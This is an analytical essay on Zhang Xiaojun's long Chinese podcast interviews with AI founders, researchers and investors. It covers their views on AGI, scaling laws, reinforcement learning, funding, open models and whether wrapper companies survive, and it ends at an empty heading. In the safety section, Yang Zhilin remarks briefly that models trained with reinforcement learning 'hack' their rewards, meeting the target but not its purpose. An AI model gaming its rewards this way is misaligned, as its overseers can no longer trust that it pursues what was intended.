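# Zhang Xiaojun's AI interviews: the questions she asks about AGI, scaling, business and the China–US gap

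## Zhang Xiaojun, her interviews and her own stated views

Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺) is a Chinese business journalist who conducts very long interviews with the founders, researchers and investors of China's technology industry. She has written for the Tencent News column "Periscope" (潜望). Since April 2022 she has hosted a podcast whose title means roughly "Zhang Xiaojun's business interviews", and she founded the studio that makes it, 语言即世界 ("Language Is the World"). In her AI interviews she repeatedly asks whether the guest believes in AGI, whether making models bigger will keep improving them, how a model company can earn money, whether it should give its models away, and whether China can catch up with fewer chips.

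Four terms recur throughout. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, though her guests set the threshold differently. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies need to train and run models. An open-weight model, which the guests usually call "open source", is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service.

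### The programme and the awards

Pod Engine's directory page for the podcast *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录* lists 161 episodes, dated from 29 April 2022 to 21 October 2026. That averages about two episodes every three weeks, although the directory lists the show as weekly. According to the programme's own description, the conversations last two to seven hours.

That is long even for China, where long podcasts are normal. *对话的力量* ("The Power of Dialogue"; Li Mengying, 2025), a Fudan University study of Chinese podcasts, puts the average episode on the app Xiaoyuzhou at 59 minutes. The university worked with the app on the study, which is a reason to be cautious about its favourable view of podcasts, but less so about the average length. The researchers also searched titles and descriptions for 16 AI keywords and found 1,625 episodes, with bursts after ChatGPT, after OpenAI's video generator Sora and after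 the Chinese company DeepSeek opened its models. Zhang is one of many hosts covering AI, but the researchers drew on three of her episodes for their account of how the industry argued about Sora.

Her description claims 13 journalism awards, including one from the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA) in each of the years 2022, 2023 and 2024. SOPA's records confirm only the 2024 award under her name. SOPA (2024) gave its Chinese-language award for technology reporting to "张小珺 Benita Zhang" of Tencent News, for a story about the venture capitalist Bob Xu handing over to Anna Fang. SOPA (2022) gave the same award to Tencent News for a piece on the collapse of China's bicycle-sharing companies, by "Jun Zhang and Siyi Li 张珺、李思谊". Jun Zhang is very likely Zhang Xiaojun, since the outlet matches and "Jùn" appears in the podcast's title, but the name isn't identical. SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2023)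 lists a different outlet, Jiemian News, as the winner of the Chinese technology prize, for a story about TikTok. It doesn't name the writers, so it's unclear whether Zhang wrote that story.

In 2022 the judges praised the bicycle story for its many interviews and for trying to give every player a voice. In 2024 they praised Zhang's "rare access to key sources". The runner-up that year, from Initium Media, took nearly the opposite approach. Its reporter gave prompts to Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, and wrote about its responses, including signs of a censored speech environment. Zhang's method shows what insiders think and how they made decisions, but it does not test whether their products work.

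### The interviews and the state of the record

Few of these conversations exist as clean English text, so the kind of record available for each one matters. The fullest is *Moonshot's Yang Zhilin looks back to a year of LLM startup* (Zhang, 2024), an edited written interview with the founder of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the assistant Kimi. StationLM's podcast-analysis page, *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, provides dates, titles and machine-generated lists of topics for the later episodes. Sozai's *Yao Shunyu* is a transcript made from the programme's AI-generated English subtitles.

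| Date | Guest | Role at the time | Form of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Yang Zhilin | Founder and chief executive, Moonshot AI | Edited text, in English translation |
| 2024 (episode 61) | Wang Xiaochuan | Founder, Baichuan, a model company | Title and brief summary in the Fudan study |
| 2024 (episode 73) | Li Guangmi | Chief executive, Shixiang Technology | Title and brief summary in the Fudan study |
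| 21 December 2025 (episode 126) | Zheng Qingsheng | Investor, Sequoia Capital China | Machine-made episode summary |
| 24 December 2025 (episode 127) | Li Guangmi | As in 2024, so far as the record goes | Title and machine-made topic list |
| 2026 | Yao Shunyu | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Machine subtitles in English |
| 28 July 2026 (episode 148) | You Kaichao | Developer of vLLM, open-source software for running models | Title and machine-made topic list |

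The Yang interview can bear the most weight. Zhang presents it as a full transcript in which she has polished some wording for readability, so it is good evidence for figures, dates, the order of the questions and the substance of the answers. It is weaker evidence for an exact phrase, because Zhang tidied the Chinese and a translator then picked the English. (At one point Yang calls building an organisation for AGI from nothing "a great satori", which is probably the translator's flourish.)

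Machine subtitles preserve the flow of a conversation but contain errors in the words and, worse, in who is speaking. Sozai labels every line of the Yao interview "Speaker A". Most of the time, context makes it obvious whether Zhang or Yao is talking. Sometimes context makes one speaker only very likely, and readers could most easily attribute an opinion to the wrong person in those lines.

A summary shows little more than what a conversation covered. StationLM's *126. 和红杉郑庆生聊* (2025), a summary of the Zheng episode, states that human behaviour is "fundamentally unpredictable" without attributing the claim to anyone. It could be Zheng's opinion or the software's compression of something more careful, so guests should not be quoted from a source like this. StationLM also gives the episode's length as 103 minutes, though the programme advertises a minimum of two hours. Either the programme's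 description is loose or this episode was an exception. Episode titles, which the programme chooses, are decent evidence of how Zhang packages an interview but poor evidence of what the guest would say under questioning.

Two prominent AI researchers are called Yao Shunyu, and both have been on the programme. The one in the table studied physics at Tsinghua University and then at Stanford, spent a year at Anthropic and joined Google's Gemini team around the start of October 2025. The other studied computer science at Tsinghua, went on to Princeton, worked at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at Tencent. They were in the same year at Tsinghua and are friends. If a quotation doesn't give an affiliation, it is worth checking which of them is speaking.

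### How she asks

The opening of the Yang interview is typical of Zhang's technique. She asked how he had been lately, remarked on the white piano at the company's entrance, and then asked what he was doing on the day ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Overseas Unicorn, another Chinese outlet that interviewed Yang at length, began by asking whether a start-up with limited chips could still manage a "moonshot", then moved on to model architectures and synthetic data.

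Yang told Zhang that he was already looking for people to form a team. She asked how he had gathered the money and the talent, and he answered that the window for raising money had lasted only one month. He started on the first round in February 2023, and thought he would have had no chance if he had started in December, January or April. Zhang summarized this as raising money in February and hiring in March and April, and Yang confirmed that this was "pretty much" right.

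Yang had recalled working out, one night in the United States, that he needed at least $100 million within a few months. Zhang then asked where he was that night and "How exactly did you calculate it?" He listed the factors (the amount of computation, the cost of training, the cost of running the model and the number of users) but gave no figures for any of them. Her next question was about the mood in Silicon Valley. A few lines later she asked how late he had stayed up that night, and he said not very late.

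I̶t is a revealing sequence in both directions.

Her questions are concrete enough that guests cannot answer them with vision alone, and they produced a date, a sum and a decision that others can check. But when the answer to "how exactly" contained no numbers, she did not press further, so readers learn that Yang did a calculation but cannot tell whether it was a good one.

Her other habit is to ask guests about the views of people who aren't present. The title of episode 61 describes Wang Xiaochuan as "responding to Zhu Xiaohu", an investor who favours applications over the pursuit of AGI. When she interviewed Yao Shunyu of Google DeepMind, she cited a well-known claim by his namesake at Tencent that AI has entered its "second half", and asked what stage he thought it had reached. Yao replied that the distinction had never been very clear to him. He thought people now worried less about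 whether AI could do a task and more about whether they had defined the task well. Zhang offered the summary that models had become a commodity, and Yao only partly agreed. He thought the leading models now look alike on published tests, but that people can still feel the differences when they use them.

Her summaries need checking, because they sometimes go beyond what the guest has said. Later in the same interview she discussed two AI agents, Manus and OpenClaw, as "wrappers", meaning products built on another company's model. She told Yao that both had been sold, Manus to Meta and OpenClaw to OpenAI, and asked whether this didn't show that wrappers cannot escape the model companies. But a few minutes earlier Yao had said that OpenClaw's author had joined OpenAI, which is not obviously a sale. The Manus deal was also undone after the recording, as noted in Sozai's transcript. The question's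 premise was therefore weaker than it sounded, though Yao's answer about how a wrapper might survive can still be useful.

### What Zhang says for herself

That question may reflect Zhang's own theory of the AI business, but it could equally be a provocation, or a view she had heard from another guest and wanted Yao to rebut. Interviewers often say things they don't believe, so a leading question is better evidence of what she thought worth arguing about than of what she believed.

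Her plainest first-person statement is about her interviewing. In the programme's description on Pod Engine, she writes that if her interviews can keep a listener company along a lonely, unknown stretch of road, and perhaps bring the destination a little closer, that is enough to make her feel warm. The statement isn't about AI, but it partly explains why her interviews are long and open gently.

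She states her own views on the industry more openly in her introduction to the Yang interview. Competition among model companies, she writes, is less a scientific contest than "a brutal battle of capital". In her account, Chinese model companies hold large sums that they must spend at once on research, while also looking for uses that would prove they are businesses, and neither a stock-market listing nor a merger offers them a clear way out. She writes that the Chinese technology world's fervour cooled abruptly in mid-2023 and that it turned to practical applications. These were her judgements as of February 2024, and they fit her earlier story on bicycle-sharing, another Chinese technology race in which investors lost large amounts of money.

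In the same introduction, she asks whether a young AI scientist can "find room to survive in the pragmatic China", the sort of line she is most quoted for.

Zhang attributes the worry behind it to "people" in general and never answers it. The contrast between an idealist and a utilitarian country is her own, and it is sympathetic to Yang, as are the title and epigraph. The title describes Yang heading towards "endless uncharted snow-capped mountains", an image adapted from his own description of the past year, and the epigraph is about enlarging humanity's dreams. But she also says his plan sounds like a dangerous tightrope walk.

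The contrast between Yang as an idealist and China as pragmatic is probably too neat. Yang told Overseas Unicorn that he wanted to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with the commercial philosophy of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and that "Oriental utilitarianism has some merits". At least some investors in China were also already willing to back him. Directly after the question, Zhang discloses that Moonshot had just raised more than $1 billion in a round led by Alibaba, at a valuation of about $2.5 billion including the new money. She published the figures although the company declined to comment on the deal.

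Zhang states few views of her own on AGI. In the introduction, she describes Moonshot as a start-up aiming at AGI and reports that industry insiders consider Yang a steadfast believer in it. She doesn't define the term there, give a date for it or say whether she shares the belief. The title of episode 73 refers to an "AGI paradigm shift", and both that title and the one for the December 2025 year-end programme describe her as "prophesying" with Li Guangmi. This wording makes the forecasts sound joint, but a title is weak evidence that she shares his predictions.

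The "AI War" in the year-end title appears, from StationLM's list of topics, to be between coalitions around two American companies, OpenAI and Google, rather than between China and the United States. Zhang comes closest to commenting on the national gap in the Yang introduction, where she says in passing that Chinese companies set out to match GPT-3.5, OpenAI's earlier model, and that Sora arrived before they had caught up with its successor, GPT-4. She was describing a moving target in early 2024, and she doesn't predict there whether anyone would catch up.

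## Whether guests believe in AGI and expect scaling to continue

In her February 2024 interview with Yang Zhilin, Zhang asked bluntly, "What is the probability that the scaling law will ultimately not work?" He answered, "About 0." She was less direct about AGI. She assumed Yang believed in it, and asked how he had prepared to found an AGI company and whether he could imagine what would happen in three years. She asked Yao Shunyu of Google DeepMind what stage AI had reached.

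Guests tend to mix three claims when they answer: that AGI is possible, that more scale is enough to reach it, and that a company should stake its future on reaching it. Someone can easily believe the first and reject the other two. Yang believed something close to all three in early 2024.

### Yang's case in February 2024

Yang's confidence comes from an argument about probability. He told Zhang that when he settled on language models in 2017, they were mainly used to rank the possible outputs of speech-recognition software, but he thought the underlying problem was much broader. A language model estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Yang argues that if tokens also cover images, video and everything else, the same kind of model can estimate how anything in the world develops. He therefore sees AGI as a wider version of the existing task that doesn't need a separate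 invention.

At Google, he learned to look for general methods that improve with more compute. He said researchers shouldn't invent a new algorithm for a problem that scaling can solve, and that the best use of a new algorithm is to make scaling work better. He called the alternative "detailed woodcarving", meaning building strange architectures that did slightly better on a dataset of one or two million tokens.

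This also explains why he wanted a company. In his account, Google had the right idea, but small groups of about five people pursued it separately. A corporate laboratory could produce the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, but not ChatGPT, which also took engineering, a product and users. He concluded that AGI needed a new kind of organisation with a lot of top-down planning.

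Zhang twice put the best-known objection to Yang. It comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who once co-wrote a paper with him. LeCun holds that language models can't learn true knowledge of the real world, and that predicting video pixel by pixel is wasteful and doomed. Yang replied that a model that compresses its data well enough can explain everything explainable, and that LeCun was mistaking current limitations for fundamental ones. But he also told her that nobody yet knew how to put video and language into one model, and that no validated architecture existed.

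### What the scaling law promises

The scaling law is the observation that a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. Only the error above a certain floor, called the reducible error, can shrink, because some things are unpredictable. As an example, Yang told Overseas Unicorn that a model naming China's capital can put over 99% of its probability on the right first character, but many different words could come next in a novel.

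Suppose, for illustration, that reducible error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Since 10 to the power −0.05 is about 0.89, ten times the compute would cut that error by about 11%, and each further tenfold increase would cut the remaining reducible error by the same percentage.

| Increase in compute | Cut in reducible error |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% |
| 100 times | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 29% |
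| About 1 million times | 50% |

Yang told Overseas Unicorn that true AGI still needed at least two to three orders of magnitude more scale, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. By this calculation, that would cut the error by only 21% to 29%. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much useful ability comes with each cut, which the scaling law doesn't predict. Yang argued that the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had unlocked many applications and that the next steps would probably unlock more, perhaps exponentially more. That prediction could be wrong even if the error kept falling smoothly.

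The sum also shows why laboratories work so hard on efficiency. Yang saw every company as following the same scaling law while trying to change the relationship it describes. One way is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, so the model can be larger for the same amount of computation. Another is synthetic data, which models generate.

### How much "about 0" covers

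Yang's forecast of "about 0" is very strong only if "scaling" means something specific, and he used the word loosely. Just before that exchange, Zhang had asked how to stop models making things up, and he said the answer was still a scaling law, but one that "scales something different". Elsewhere he talked about scaling laws for user data and for alignment, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. If growth in almost any input counts as scaling, it's hard to see what could have proved him wrong.

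Yang did not make the narrower claim that pre-training alone will keep improving models. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. He expected text data to run short during 2024, with images and video postponing the problem by a year or two. He named two milestones to Zhang, both two to three years away, and one was AI that keeps improving without human data. He also expected "some degree of AGI" within three years, meaning AI that could do many of the things people do today, possibly better.

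By November 2024 journalists were asking whether the scaling law had hit a wall. At a press meeting covered by the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, Yang said pre-training had room for another half to one generation of models, and that the leading companies would use up that room in 2025. After that, he expected the main gains to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for good results. He argued that people can't write out the reasoning for every problem, but they could label 100 examples and let the model work through the rest. He called this scaling by a different method.

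Moonshot was already acting on that judgement. At the meeting it presented k0-math, a mathematical reasoning model that it compared with OpenAI's o1 series. APPSO reported that k0-math beat the two o1 models then available on four mathematics tests, but reached only 90% and 83% of o1-mini's best performance on two harder sets of competition problems.

### AGI as a direction

The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* summarises a later interview, of about 90 minutes, which followed Moonshot's K2 model in 2025. The newsletter doesn't give the interviewer's name or the date, but it mentions a conversation a year earlier in which Yang spoke of climbing an unknown snowy mountain. Zhang's 2024 title uses the same image, so this is very likely her second interview with him. The quotations read like raw machine translation (one has "scaling load" for "scaling law"), so they are better evidence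 of his general position than of his wording.

In this interview Yang says AGI "may be a direction" and rejects the idea that anyone will climb one last step and reach it overnight. He compares the pursuit to climbing a mountain, which he hopes has no end. He points out that models already beat 99% of people in some mathematics and programming contests, and that such wins come one at a time. He also compares AI to the steam engine, where the mechanical breakthrough came quickly but the economic reorganisation took a century.

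Describing AGI as a direction is a sensible account of how AI abilities have arrived, but it's less useful as a forecast because, unlike Yang's 2024 prediction of "some degree of AGI" within three years, it can't be checked. That period ends in February 2027, and on the modest meaning Yang gave the phrase, coding agents alone make the prediction look about right. Yang's view also changed less between the two interviews than it first appears, since the 2024 phrase already implied that AGI comes in degrees.

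Yang now calls the shortage of good training data a "data wall" and an objective fact. He describes two ways round it. One is Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Adam, the usual choice, treats each parameter independently, while Muon takes account of how they depend on one another. Yang says this doubles the value of the data, so that 30 trillion tokens are as useful as 60 trillion. The gain is large, but a company can get it only once. The other is to move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training samples.

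He also distinguishes two ways to give a model more computation before it answers. It can think for longer, like a brain in a fish tank with no connection to the outside world, or it can act, see what happens and act again. The K2 work also gave some reason for caution about scaling, because one training instability appeared only at full size and smaller experiments had not predicted it.

### Li Guangmi's two forecasts

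In 2024 Li Guangmi, an investor who regularly reviews large models with Zhang, argued that pre-training might stall and that self-play reinforcement learning would take over. In self-play, a model generates its own problems or opponents and learns from the results. This is attractive because the supply of human text is finite, and self-play can produce more training data for as long as the model's owner can pay for the computing.

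Li's view is closer to Yang's than the contrast between them suggests, and they probably didn't reach their views independently. Overseas Unicorn credits three interviewers for its February 2024 conversation with Yang, including "guangmi", who is very probably Li. In that conversation, Yang predicted both the shortage of text and a shift towards data that models generate for themselves.

How much credit Li deserves for his forecast depends partly on when he made it. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The record gives only "2024" as the date of Li's episode, so it's unclear whether he spoke before the release. News reports about a reasoning project at OpenAI were circulating by July, so a forecast from late summer would be less impressive than one from the spring.

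The forecast was mostly right. In Sozai's transcript, Yao Shunyu recalls that around early 2025 his colleagues at Anthropic worried about whether they could catch up with OpenAI in reasoning. Yang described compute moving towards reinforcement learning in both 2024 and 2025. But pre-training slowed without stopping, since Moonshot was still enlarging its base model and getting more out of its data. "Self-play" also describes much of what worked only loosely. According to The AI Corner, coding agents improved fastest because software can check code automatically. The model makes its own attempts, but external tests determine whether they succeed.

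Li made his second forecast in the episode of 24 December 2025, which Zhang introduced by saying that the mood around AGI was becoming realistic again. He named the next paradigm as online learning, in which a model keeps learning from new experience after it has gone into use. StationLM's transcript of the episode is mostly garbled, but in some intact Chinese passages Li says that OpenAI and newer laboratories such as SSI and Thinking Machines are all betting on a new paradigm, and that a model able to learn by itself would learn faster from less data. He compares it with the mobile internet, which he thinks grew ten times bigger than the desktop internet because it absorbed people's preferences through daily interaction. According to StationLM's summary, he also likens online learning to nuclear fusion because it would be a big deal if it worked.

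The summary gives "70–80% of capability" for pre-training and "30–50%" for reinforcement learning. These can't be shares of one total, because even the lowest figures add up to 100% and leave nothing for online learning. Li may have meant that pre-training was 70–80% of the way to its limit and reinforcement learning 30–50%. This is a guess, but it makes more sense and fits a remark at about the same point in the transcript that pre-training still has some room.

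Yao told Zhang in early 2026 that he saw no application with a true data flywheel, in which use improves the product and the better product attracts more use. Yang had offered a reason two years earlier, when he told Overseas Unicorn that user data from one generation of base model is worth little as long as the next generation is much better. He still thought learning from users would eventually matter more than enlarging the base model.

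The forecast is also hard to judge because it depends on what counts as online learning. Yang expected personalisation to come from very long context, which would let a model take in a user's whole history at once without changing its parameters. Li mentioned both longer context and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Li will probably be right quite soon if a chatbot that remembers its user counts. The forecast is much bolder if the model itself has to keep learning from everyone who uses it, and Yao's remark suggests that this hadn't happened by early 2026.

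### What the two Yao Shunyus add

The Yao Shunyu who is now at Tencent gave AI's current stage its best-known label in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. The essay argues that researchers now have a general recipe that works, which combines large-scale language pre-training, more data and compute, and models that reason and act. It says the harder task now is to define the right problems and evaluate the results. Yao treats scale as one necessary ingredient, but no longer as the most interesting question.

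The Google DeepMind researcher who shares his name finds that label unclear, but he gave Zhang nearly the same answer, stressing the importance of defining the task well.

The DeepMind Yao explains why scale alone doesn't determine what models can do. He thinks Google's Gemini team, OpenAI and Anthropic aren't really worried about failing to catch up, and that the hard part is deciding what to do. For a long time the differences between their models mostly reflected what each company had chosen to prioritise, because good data for a particular skill takes time and effort to build. He gives the example of early pre-training, when models turned out to be surprisingly good at writing code and at first nobody knew why. One possible reason, he says, is that code on GitHub, where programmers share their work, was of much higher quality than the average web page. If so, the models' coding ability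 came partly from better data and not only from scale.

Neither man's diagnosis depends on a date for AGI, and the term no longer separates the camps very well. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that Tsinghua University and the model company Zhipu brought Yang, Tencent's Yao and other leading researchers together in Beijing on 10 January 2026 for a summit called AGI-Next.

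### Whether to stake a company on it

The sharpest disagreement is over how to act on a belief in AGI. Zhang asked Yang about the view of Zhu Xiaohu, an investor who backs only applications. As she quoted him, Zhu thinks a few months of training on Meta's Llama model is enough to start replacing human workers. He objects to spending heavily on frontier models before anyone has found a product that people want, but he is hardly sceptical about AI itself.

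Yang replied that application companies depend on technology that keeps changing. Firms that had spent years on customer-service and dialogue systems lost their advantage when general language models arrived, and he warned that a company focused only on applications might be crushed within a year. Zhang objected that such a company could quietly upgrade its underlying model. He answered, "But you can't make it bigger than them."

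This is a good argument against relying on a thin layer of software, but a weaker one for founding a small model company, which can't easily outspend the giants either. Yang seems to have known this. He put the chance of scaling failing at about zero, but told Zhang near the end of the interview that he accepted that he might fail himself.

In December 2025, Li thought it highly certain that existing methods could make models smarter than most white-collar workers, and that the outcome would then depend on whether AI or people were cheaper. But he advised investors to hold a basket of companies, because the leaders keep changing and the final winner is hard to pick. Founders can't diversify that way, and Yao told Zhang that start-ups have to make bets. When she asked what he would choose himself, though, he said he would secure a small win first, provided it had a large upside.

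### Questions about danger

Zhang raised the dangers of AI in the 2024 interview by asking Yang about Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who has repeatedly called for attention to AI safety. Yang said Hinton's concern showed great confidence in how far the technology would advance, which made Hinton the opposite of LeCun. Yang treated the warning as a forecast about capability and did not respond to the warning itself, and Zhang moved on to hallucination.

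Later she asked what he would do "to protect humanity" if he ended up running an AI empire. He replied that some preconditions for thinking about this were missing, but that Moonshot was willing to work with others in society and add more safety measures to its models. When she asked what he would least like to see if AGI kept developing, he said he was rather optimistic.

Yang expected some degree of AGI within three years and saw almost no chance that scaling would fail, so he had less reason than most people to call the question of safeguards premature, even though it was reasonable to say in early 2024 that nobody could yet design them for systems that didn't exist. His answer to Overseas Unicorn about explaining how models work has a similar weakness. He said that a model that almost never makes things up doesn't need to explain itself, because what it says is correct. That may be true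 of factual answers, but it is less reassuring for an agent that acts on someone's behalf, because people also need to know what the agent is trying to do.

These exchanges can't show how often Zhang raises the subject across all the episodes Pod Engine lists. StationLM lists AI safety and alignment among the topics of Li's December 2025 episode, but its transcript is too garbled to tell who raised them or what Li thought.

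In the 2025 interview that is very likely Zhang's, the interviewer asked Yang whether AI would destroy human civilisation. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, he didn't think so, but he said nobody could claim there was no risk and that people could do a lot about it. He sees AI as a magnifier of civilisation and expects it to take over most creative work in time, while leaving experience and love to people. He answered more fully than in 2024, though the newsletter's account includes no specific safeguards.

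Yang came closer to a concrete control problem when he talked about management. He said people managed through rewards can "hack" them, meeting the target but not its purpose. Models do the same under reinforcement learning, the method by which he now expects scaling to continue. He admitted he hadn't yet found the right balance for his own staff.

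## How AI companies can make money, and whether to open their models

Yang Zhilin and the investor Zhu Xiaohu disagree about what an AI company needs first. Yang raised money to build a strong model and expected a business to follow, while Zhu wanted to see paying customers before he invested. Zhang interviewed both men in 2024 and asked later guests about the dispute, but they argued more about who keeps the profit once AI products sell.

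### Yang's plan for the money

The $100 million Yang thought he needed within a few months was only enough to get started. His first round, in the one-month window of February 2023, raised less than $100 million, and a second brought the year's total to nearly 2 billion yuan (about $280 million). Zhang put the total including the February 2024 round at about 9 billion yuan, roughly 13 times his original estimate.

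Yang needed most of this money for the next generation or two of models, not to match existing ones. He told Zhang that neither GPT-4 nor Sora would cost that much, and he told Overseas Unicorn that training GPT-4 had cost only tens of millions of dollars. He expected true AGI to cost hundreds of billions, so at some point the business would have to pay for the research.

So Yang wanted revenue, but he wouldn't let early sales decide whether the research deserved money. Zhang raised Zhu's view that the hardest thing to find is product-market fit, where a product meets enough demand to support a business. Yang replied that he cared about how AI would change the world in ten to twenty years, not about finding that fit in the next year or two. But he also said that having no users and no revenue was "definitely not okay", and he thought he could more or less see the beginning of a fit.

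His business plan was vague, though parts of it can be checked. Moonshot would serve consumers, while many rivals chose business customers because income from them was more certain. He thought that an AGI company might charge for each task, like an outsourcing firm, and that advertising would play an important role.

According to Ermao's *Kimi's problem is not with its competitors, but with its starting point*, by April 2026 Moonshot was charging partly for the work its models did. Each web search cost $0.005 plus a charge for the text it returned, and one-click deployment of the agent Kimi Claw required a subscription of at least $31 a month. This is fairly close to charging by the task. Moonshot was also selling tools for documents, spreadsheets and code, so it had moved well beyond a consumer chatbot.

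Investors valued Moonshot at more than $18 billion by March 2026, up from about $2.5 billion two years earlier. Ermao says the valuation had quadrupled in three months, so most of the rise came at the end of that period. The column also compares Moonshot's cash at the end of 2025 with figures for two Chinese competitors from around the time they listed in Hong Kong.

| Company | Cash and cash equivalents | Wider measure of available funds |
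|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | More than 10 billion yuan (the column doesn't say which measure) | |
| MiniMax | About 2.49 billion yuan | About 7.21 billion yuan |
| Zhipu | About 2.55 billion yuan | About 3.21 billion yuan |

This is good evidence that Yang can raise money, but only weak evidence that Moonshot can earn it. He told staff at the end of 2025 that the company was in no rush to go public, but within about three months Bloomberg reported that it was in early talks with banks about a Hong Kong listing. Ermao thinks both can be true, because a company that doesn't need money to survive may still want it for more expensive competition.

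Yang told Zhang that a company must scale its model and its user base at the same time, which he regards as a principle. Ermao's main criticism is that doing both at once makes Moonshot need so much capital, especially when it competes with giants that already own the office software and the developer tools.

### What Zhu Xiaohu changed

Zhu, who runs the venture firm GSR Ventures, made his "realist" case to Tencent News in 2024. He said he believed in "applications and those that can commercialise immediately", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms' AI*. He had backed no Chinese language-model company the year before, and he attributed other funds' investments to a fear of missing out. He called Yang and Baichuan's Wang Xiaochuan excellent technologists, but said they hadn't made clear to him how they would make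 money.

He had a good argument, because Chinese developers were offering more than 200 large language models, so any single one was likely to fail even if the technology was a great success. His critics thought that such a strict test would deprive research of funding. Lu Zhiwu, a professor who advised a model start-up, complained that investors always asked him how he would make money and beat the big technology companies. Those are reasonable questions, but a laboratory may be unable to answer them when it most needs funding.

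In February 2025, the month after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Zhu told Zhang that the company had impressed him so much that he would invest in it. This seemed a large change, since DeepSeek was a research-led model company that gave its models away.

Zhu's promise was also easy to make, because he never had to choose a price or put up the money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was turning investors away at about that time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Nover in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*. Liang was reluctant to take money that might change the company's policy of free, open models.

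His advice to founders hardly changed. At the 2025 Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, he was still urging start-ups not to train foundation models, as TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"* reported. He seems to have made an exception for DeepSeek rather than changed his general view.

He did become more demanding about applications. At the forum he dismissed them as "shell wrappers" and said lasting value came from things such as deep integration into a customer's work, proprietary hardware or specialised data. In 2024 he asked whether an application could earn money immediately, and now he also asked why a competitor couldn't copy it.

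According to TMTPost, Zhu said many Chinese AI start-ups had reported revenue growth of over 10% a week and 20% a month. Over a year, growth of 10% a week would multiply revenue about 140 times, but 20% a month would multiply it only about nine times. A young company with very little revenue can grow 10% a week for a few weeks, so the claim gives little indication of how large these businesses were or how long the growth lasted.

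By September 2025 he was stressing a different number, the share of customers who stay. Liu (2025), in *User Loyalty Is Key for AI Startups to Win Investors*, reports him saying that people will pay for a new AI product in the first month and may stop in the second. Suppose a company has 100 customers, loses half of them every month and wants to grow by 20% a month. It must find 70 new customers to reach 120, and 84 the month after. Fast growth can therefore hide how few people want to keep the product.

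Zhu returned to Zhang's programme for a later episode on bubbles and applications. According to StationLM's summary, the investor Li Guangmi told Zhang in December 2025 that the AI market is a war, not a bubble, in which capital favours the largest companies and the losers get nothing back. Li is much more optimistic about models than Zhu is. But if he's right about the market, most founders should still take Zhu's advice and leave training large models to someone else.

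### Whether a wrapper can survive

In early 2026, Zhang and Yao Shunyu of Google DeepMind discussed the problem facing founders who build on models they don't own. Yao thought most lasting advantages currently lay in the model. The obvious alternative is a data flywheel, but he had yet to see one work. Apart from coding, he didn't think any hugely successful use of AI was truly new. He saw chatbots as an extension of search that lets people ask follow-up questions.

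His main example was Cursor, which makes a code editor. In Sozai's transcript, he says Anthropic and Cursor were close partners, with Anthropic supplying the model and Cursor the product. Anthropic then built its own coding product, Claude Code, which became very successful. Cursor responded by training its own model, Composer.

Cursor is in danger because Anthropic, which it pays for an essential input, also wants its customers. Anthropic can presumably give its own product a new model early, or charge a price Cursor can't match while paying Anthropic for each use. Yao also expects coding tools to be a winner-takes-all market, because they serve professionals who use them to be productive. He thought that Cursor, though it might be the fastest-growing start-up in the field, felt a strong sense of crisis.

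Yao could imagine two ways for a wrapper to survive. It can quickly win a large share of users before the model companies notice, then have its own model ready by the time they catch up. He thought Cursor was attempting this. Or it can choose a market too small for the model companies to bother with. Yao's example was Midjourney, the image generator, which he thought Google could copy with some effort, money and data but probably wouldn't.

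Yang had also cited Midjourney in 2024, when he conceded to Zhang that some companies could do well by focusing only on applications. But he and Yao explain its success differently. Yang told Overseas Unicorn that Midjourney's users were already improving its product through their data, which would be a defence against a larger company. If Yao is right, Midjourney is safe only as long as Google has higher priorities.

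He roughly estimated the founder's choice as a one-in-ten-thousand chance at something big against a 1% chance of securing something small. The big success would have to be worth more than 100 times as much to be the better bet on average. An investor with many companies might accept those odds, but a founder has only one company, so Yao's own preference for a small win with room to grow looks sensible.

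Yao said outsiders get a head start because a large company has to check the legal risks, protect its brand and set aside resources to serve a product before releasing it. OpenClaw, for example, could reach everything on a user's computer, and he thought Google would never release a product that required people to buy a second machine for safety. His impression was that people at Google had been working on something similar before OpenClaw came out, so a wrapper's head start is probably short.

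Yao works for a model company, so it's unsurprising that he thinks the advantage lies in models. His argument is also hard to reconcile with his view that the leading models look alike on paper, because a wrapper could switch between interchangeable models and make their suppliers compete. He didn't think they were fully interchangeable, though, and rated Claude best at using tools. His claim is most plausible if it means that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic share an advantage over everyone else but have little advantage over each other.

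A company that shares an advantage with two strong competitors won't necessarily make large profits. Zeng Ming, a former chief strategist at Alibaba, went further in an episode of 3 September 2026. The episode's title on Pod Engine includes the forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably not be the big winners of the "native era", presumably the period when companies build products around AI from the start. The title also presents the conversation as a view of industrial history, so he may have been reasoning from earlier technologies whose first leaders lost out, but that is a guess.

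The forecast is less extreme than it sounds, since both companies could become large and profitable and still earn less than a company that builds on their work. But it conflicts with Yao's view of where the advantages lie. It also fits badly with Li's prediction of a contest between coalitions around OpenAI and Google, at least if the winner takes most of the profit.

### What model companies can charge

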